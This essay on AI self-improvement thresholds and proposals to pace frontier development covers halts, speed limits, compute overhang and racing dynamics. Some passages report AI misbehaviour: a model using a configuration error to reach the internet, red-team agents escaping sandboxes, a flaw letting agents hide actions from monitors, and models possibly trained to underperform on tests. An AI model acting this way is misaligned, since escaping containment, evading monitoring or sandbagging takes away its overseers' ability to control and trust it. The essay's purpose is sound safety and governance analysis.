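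OpenAI describes its progress on self-improvement mainly as an achievement. In September it said that it had met its goal of an automated research intern and was making "strong progress" towards an automated researcher by March 2028. The researcher would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Fortune (2026) also quotes the company's figure that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. That ratio can't be turned into a progress multiplier without knowing how useful the agents' work was.

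### What it costs to wait for proof

OpenAI doesn't specify how long "several months" is. At a steady 5x, three months equal 15 baseline months of progress, four equal 20, and six equal 30. If a dangerous capability is 24 baseline months away when progress reaches 5x, it arrives in 4.8 months, before a five-month test is over.

AI advances further during the same delay if the pace of progress is rising. If the multiplier doubles every four months, it rises from 5x to 8.4x during a three-month test, and AI makes about 20 baseline months of progress. During a six-month test, it reaches 14x and AI makes 53 baseline months of progress. If the multiplier instead doubles with every 12 baseline months of progress, it rises from 5x to more than 35x in three months.

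A company might also pass through the entire acceleration before the test ends. In the fastest of the three runs of Forethought's model described earlier, the pace stays above 5x for only 3.8 months, so a four-month test would miss it. By the time the pace drops back below 5x, the company has made about five years of overall progress.

The arrival of a superhuman research scientist doesn't give much earlier warning, although the framework calls it a leading indicator. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, AI reaches a similar standard roughly two months after overall progress reaches 5x, when the software multiplier is 25 and overall progress is about 13x. That is only about a month before a three-month test at 5x would end.

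*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the threshold on these grounds and adds that nobody could measure it as written. The framework doesn't define a generational improvement or say how to tell whether two steps between models are equivalent. Someone who wanted to avoid a halt could argue that the latest model was only half a generation ahead.

### False alarms and earlier warnings

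There is good reason to require that acceleration last for months, because halting development is very expensive for a company and the pace over a few weeks is a poor guide to the trend. Claude Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's index implied a pace of 3x over two months, but on Epoch's scale the model was roughly on trend. A company that had promised to halt at the first reading of 3x would have halted in April, possibly because of one unusually large training run. After a few false alarms like that, staff and investors would probably stop taking the threshold seriously.

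Requiring several high readings in a row makes false alarms much less likely. Suppose the true pace is 3x, and each monthly measurement has a 10% chance of coming out at 5x or more by luck. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 72%. If the company acts only after three such readings in a row, the chance falls to about 1%.

The same rule can badly delay a true alarm. If the true pace is exactly 5x, about half of the readings will come out too low, and it takes 14 months on average to get three high ones in a row. In that time, AI would make 70 months of progress at the baseline pace. In practice the errors would not be independent, because one very good model raises several readings, so requiring three high readings would prevent fewer false alarms and cause less delay than in this example.

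Acting at a lower threshold of acceleration can gain more time than shortening the test that confirms the threshold has been reached. Suppose that when progress reaches 2x, a dangerous capability is 24 months away at the baseline rate, and the multiplier doubles every four months. The capability then arrives after 6.5 months. A company that acts immediately has 6.5 months if its threshold is 2x, 4.2 months if it is 3x, and 1.2 months if it is 5x. If the company waits for three months of proof at 5x, it acts 1.8 months too late.

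Some possible indicators don't require measuring the pace of progress. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August came out on 17 September, seven weeks before METR's assessment. If the company had agreed in advance to strengthen its security once Claude led a quarter of the work, it could have started then. Mint reports that Anthropic plans to publish such figures regularly. However, the company's own model produces the ratings, and the work Claude leads may not be the work that most affects the speed of progress.

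*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes to halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months, as measured by an independent body. This is more precise than OpenAI's test, but METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Two months of full-time work is about 20 times as long, so someone would first have to build and test a set of tasks that take people weeks. The threshold might not be an early warning either. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches two months around September 2027, later than some forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher.

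The proposal for an independent body has better support. The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report showed that a company judging whether it has crossed its own threshold can describe a narrow margin as a comfortable one without saying anything false.

A policy can also use both early and late thresholds, because they can trigger different responses. Starting an outside audit or buying security equipment after a false alarm wastes some money, but a company that halts unnecessarily could lose its position in the market. It makes sense, then, to take the cheap steps on weak evidence at 2x and to require stronger evidence for a halt. Many of the slowest steps are cheap, so this would also start them while each calendar month brings fewer baseline months of AI progress than it would at a higher multiple.

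## Whether slowing development would widen the window

If oversight can't go much faster, AI progress could be slowed instead. *Pacing* means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without necessarily stopping it. If progress would otherwise run at 10x, a gap of 24 baseline months would last 2.4 calendar months. Holding progress to 2x would extend it to 12. A safeguard that takes a year to build would be ready just in time at 2x, instead of more than nine months late.

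The limit has to start early in the window. If progress runs at 10x for a month before the limit takes effect, the window is eight months rather than 12.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for more time than that. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), he wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. For a gap of 24 baseline months, progress would have to slow to these rates:

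| Pace without a limit | Window without a limit | Pace that adds one year | Pace that adds two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12 months | 1x | 0.7x |
| 5x | 4.8 months | 1.4x | 0.8x |
| 10x | 2.4 months | 1.7x | 0.9x |

Adding two years to the window would require slower progress than before AI contributed much to research. A smaller slowdown would be enough if the dangerous capability were further away. If reaching it would take 48 months at the baseline pace, limiting the acceleration to 1.7x instead of 10x would add about two years.

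### What a lead is worth

A company that slows down alone risks losing its lead. If it is six baseline months ahead and stops completely, a rival catches up in three months at 2x, 1.2 months at 5x, and 0.6 months (about 18 days) at 10x. Using up the whole lead therefore adds little time during a fast takeoff. At 10x, the leader could take three months instead of 2.4 to cross the 24-month gap, but the rival would cross it at the same time.

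This assumes that both sides are equally fast, but a rival with weaker AI may be slower. Suppose the leader's multiplier doubles every four calendar months and the rival follows the same path six months behind. When the leader reaches 10x, the rival is at 3.5x and about 37 baseline months behind. If the leader stopped then, the rival would still need six months to catch up. The lead stays the same length in calendar time if rivals speed up only as their own models improve. It shrinks if they can steal the leader's models or learn quickly from them.

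AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that US companies lead Chinese ones by about four to eight months. If US companies halted, the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the output of American models (distillation). That implies China alone would advance at a third to two-thirds of its present speed. The estimate is rough, but it matters because the time China needs to catch up limits how long the United States could slow down by itself.

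### What people have proposed

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that chief executives and chief scientists were among them. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI research. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted mechanisms for later use, not an immediate slowdown. They did not propose a limit or a way to check compliance with one.

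Amodei went further in September with a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first step. According to Diario TI's *Dario Amodei advierte sobre los riesgos de la IA* (2026), Anthropic's evaluators may examine training, document incidents and publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control, with limited exceptions for sensitive information. But his essay did not include a timetable, a limit on computing power or a common measure of how much each company should slow down. Evaluators could therefore report Anthropic's pace but would have no agreed limit to compare it with.

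*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Amodei presents these legislative principles as a minimum. Mowshowitz is less confident than Amodei that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small.

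The media scholar Dave Karpf raises a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A limit that held every company to the same pace would also protect Anthropic's lead. That is a good reason for someone else to set the limit, but it doesn't show that a limit would fail to widen the window.

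#### AI Futures Project's four options

The most detailed plan comes from AI Futures Project, which wrote it in about a week after the letter and calls it tentative. It has four options for US companies:

| Option | What companies would have to do | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their computing power to serve outside customers | Auditors with access to records of how chips are used |
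| Minimum shares | Use at least 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research | The same auditors, and the public, since companies would publish the safety work |
| Older AI only | Do AI research only with AI that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors who can see what staff use AI for |
| Risk limit | Keep the estimated existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control) below, for example, 1% a month | Several independent risk assessors |

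The minimum shares leave 5% for improving capabilities. A company could disguise capabilities research as safety research, since much work serves both. To discourage this, the group would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that hid capabilities research in its safety work would then pay for it and share the gains with every competitor. But a company might also keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, so the group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked.

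To estimate roughly how much this could slow progress, suppose a company used half of its chips to improve capabilities before the rule. The group assumes that published safety work helps capabilities as much as another 5% of the chips would, so the effective share falls to 10%, a fifth of what it was. If AI labour and experiment compute both fall to a fifth, software progress also falls to a fifth under the equal-powers rule. A company that would have progressed at 5x then progresses at about 1.4x, and the window grows from 4.8 months to 17. One that would have progressed at 10x progresses at 2.4x, and the window grows from 2.4 months to 10. This assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old pace and leaves out the one-time setback from having fewer chips for training.

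However, the pace under a fixed share still rises as AI improves. The group dislikes this about its own proposal because most of the extra time comes while AI is relatively weak, and the group would rather have that time later.

The rule about older AI slows the later stages more. It puts at least nine months between training a model and using it to build the next one. If the multiplier doubles with every 12 baseline months of progress and the rule starts at 2x, the company has to go back to AI from when progress ran at about 1x. A gap of 24 baseline months then lasts about 14 calendar months instead of 6.5. Progress reaches 5x after about 20 months instead of five, and the climb from 5x to 10x takes 4.6 months instead of 1.7. If AI contributes little to research, the rule slows progress little, so people who doubt that takeoff will be fast have less reason to oppose it. Auditors would still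 have to decide which uses of AI count as AI research.

The group prefers the risk limit if assessors can apply it well, because a company could then keep going when it had good evidence of safety and would have to stop when it didn't. In the group's example, the limit is meant to reduce the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75%, if companies go at full speed, to around 40%, which is still alarming. A monthly limit can't cap the total risk unless someone also limits how long the dangerous period lasts. If three companies each incur a 1% risk every month, the total reaches about 42% after a year and a half. If the rule stretched the dangerous period to two and a half years, the total would reach about 60%, and keeping it at 40% would require a monthly limit of about 0.6% per company.

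#### Thresholds and speed limits

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes slowing only the research activities likely to cause serious and irreversible harm. Analysts would set thresholds beforehand. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from those activities to safety research, defences or wider use of existing AI. IFP also proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop technology for checking compliance and build a fully verifiable data centre.

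IFP also notes that capabilities might still improve much faster under this form of pacing than they do today. This makes the pacing easier to accept for people who want rapid progress, but it could leave the window short. If the thresholds allowed a five-fold acceleration, a gap of 24 baseline months would last less than five months.

The September paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. They want companies to report standard figures to governments and auditors, such as the share of their AI research that AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI agents. They suggest that independent auditors could work permanently inside some companies, like the resident inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants.

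Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period. For example, a limit of six baseline months of progress per quarter would hold a company to twice the baseline pace. Governments could also work with the companies that run data centres to prepare ways to pause particular AI research jobs there. The paper does not recommend a particular speed, and it warns that a government could abuse such powers by slowing research everywhere except at a company it favours.

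Reporting would help governments decide when to use a limit, but it would not slow development by itself. Inspectors would also have a difficult task. Olson (2026) writes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

### What governments and companies have done

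The US government has restricted finished models but not the pace of research. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company also builds frontier models, thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could voluntarily withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model protects people from its misuse, but it does not give a company more time to contain its next model and might free some chips for research.

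President Trump opposes a slowdown. In late September, CBS News quoted him saying the US is "not going to be putting on brakes". Days later, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amodei writes that the accord supports steps similar to embedded evaluators. But it is voluntary, and the internal controls and outside auditors it covers would not by themselves limit how fast any company develops AI, so Nvidia's signature doesn't show that it would accept a slowdown. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry doesn't need one, as ETV Bharat reported, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

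The companies' own pauses were short and covered only part of their work. In August, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote at the end of that month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause, which covered training of its most capable models, began in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

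Eleven days is 3.6 baseline months of progress at 10x and less than one at 2x. OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training. So a pause of less than two weeks can be useful when staff know what to test and can fix what they find, but it would be too short for most of the safeguards and audits described earlier. Outsiders also had to rely largely on OpenAI's word. After a separate review, METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

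### If rivals keep going

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies that want to slow down may still race. Each might prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing, but each gains an advantage by going faster, whatever the others do.

A law could remove this problem among US companies, because it would bar all of them from racing. Companies might also slow down step by step without a law if they all trusted the same risk assessors and could see one another's results. AI Futures Project considers this possible but fragile, since a single company could restart the race.

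A US law wouldn't bind China. The group replies that the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again before it lost its lead. Racing also gains a US company almost no lead if China can steal its superhuman model soon after it is built, and it shortens the window for everyone. A slower company that used the time to secure its models might have a larger lead when it mattered. This argument depends on companies improving their security during the slowdown, which a speed limit alone wouldn't require.

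The group expects a US slowdown to provide at most about a year of extra time, and an international agreement to provide years or possibly decades. Its earlier plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes, would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. But an agreement has to cover hidden data centres, and governments have more means of cheating than companies do. Inspectors would need tools such as devices that monitor the network connections between chips, which is partly why IFP and Chan and colleagues want work on verification to start now.

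### When unused compute builds up

If companies keep buying chips during a pause, they will have more computing power when it ends. People call this a compute overhang. In the worst case, progress afterwards is so much faster that the pause makes the dangerous period shorter.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a post on an online forum, shows how a pause could make takeoff faster. Capability in the model depends on spending, chip efficiency and software efficiency, and takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability. If software research stops while spending grows, AI reaches that level with more chips and less efficient software. That leaves many easy software improvements to find, and more chips to run the AI researchers who look for them. In the model, using up the room for more spending three times as fast before takeoff roughly doubles the top speed of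 takeoff. The post's author chose several of the inputs arbitrarily and warns that the model may be wrong in important ways.

Suppose a company progressing at 5x the baseline pace halts for a year while its stock of chips doubles. It can then run twice as many AI researchers and experiments, which doubles the speed of its software progress and raises its overall pace to 9.5x. Progress that would take 24 months at the baseline pace takes 2.5 months after the halt, compared with 4.8 months without one. Including the halt, people still have 14.5 months in total. A larger training run could also cause a sudden jump when development resumes, which would shorten the 2.5 months further.

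The halt in this example therefore still adds time despite the overhang, but all of the added time comes before the restart. People can use it to improve security, build monitoring and study existing models, but they get less time with the stronger models that come afterwards. A speed limit that stays in force after the halt would prevent the burst, so the danger is greatest if the limit suddenly collapses. AI Futures Project worries about this more for long international agreements, because unused compute would have years to build up. Under its international plan, each side threatens to destroy the other's chips if the agreement fails. This threat might discourage cheating but would be extremely dangerous to carry out.

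### Delayed benefits and hidden progress

Slower AI progress would also delay medicines and other technologies. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, accepts that this is a real drawback. If a benefit is 24 baseline months away, limiting the acceleration to 2x instead of 10x would delay it by 9.6 months, on top of the time that testing and adoption take at any pace. The delay would do less harm if companies used the freed chips to run existing AI for hospitals, laboratories and businesses, as IFP and AI Futures Project propose.

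Cheating is a harder problem. If the limit applies to test scores, a company could train its models to do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could often detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, or by having AI search the company's research records. Limits on computing power are easier to check, but companies could get round them too, for example by paying an outside firm to generate training data. Even during a complete pause, researchers could make existing models more efficient to run, and the company could stockpile data for its next training run.

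### Slowing now or saving a pause for later

A three-month halt adds three months to the window whether AI progress is running at 2x or 10x speed. The timing still matters because researchers can learn different things at each stage and because a country or company can tolerate only so much delay. AI Futures Project would use most of that delay late, when AI is more dangerous but can also help more with safety work. It is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the Automated Coder milestone, when AI fully automates software engineering. Its members disagree about whether it should begin immediately.

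Waiting to pause works best if the lead does not shrink in calendar time. A leader that is six months ahead at the baseline pace can pause for three months when both sides run at 2x, but for only 18 days if it waits until both run at 10x. If the rival stays six calendar months behind, waiting does not shorten the possible pause. Better security makes a steady calendar lead more likely, so a government that plans to pause late has a strong reason to protect its companies' models early.

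The late pause may also never happen. Leaders may change their minds or still be arguing about whether AI has reached the agreed milestone when it passes the next one. The group therefore suggests starting now with a modest trial in which companies use 5–20% of their computing power for published safety research. Auditors and companies could then find faults in the rules while progress runs at about 2x.

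Noah Smith doubts that the timing matters much. He argues on Noahpinion that if an intelligence explosion is possible, halving the pace might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, but could not prevent it. He thinks a complete halt is unachievable and that alignment research would fall behind as soon as the explosion began. If he is right about alignment, an ordinary slowdown only postpones the problem. But a delay of two to five years is at least as long as Amodei asks for, and it is enough time to build several safeguards that each take a year, one after another. Smith also doesn't account for a rule that keeps the newest AI out of AI research, which would slow the explosion itself.
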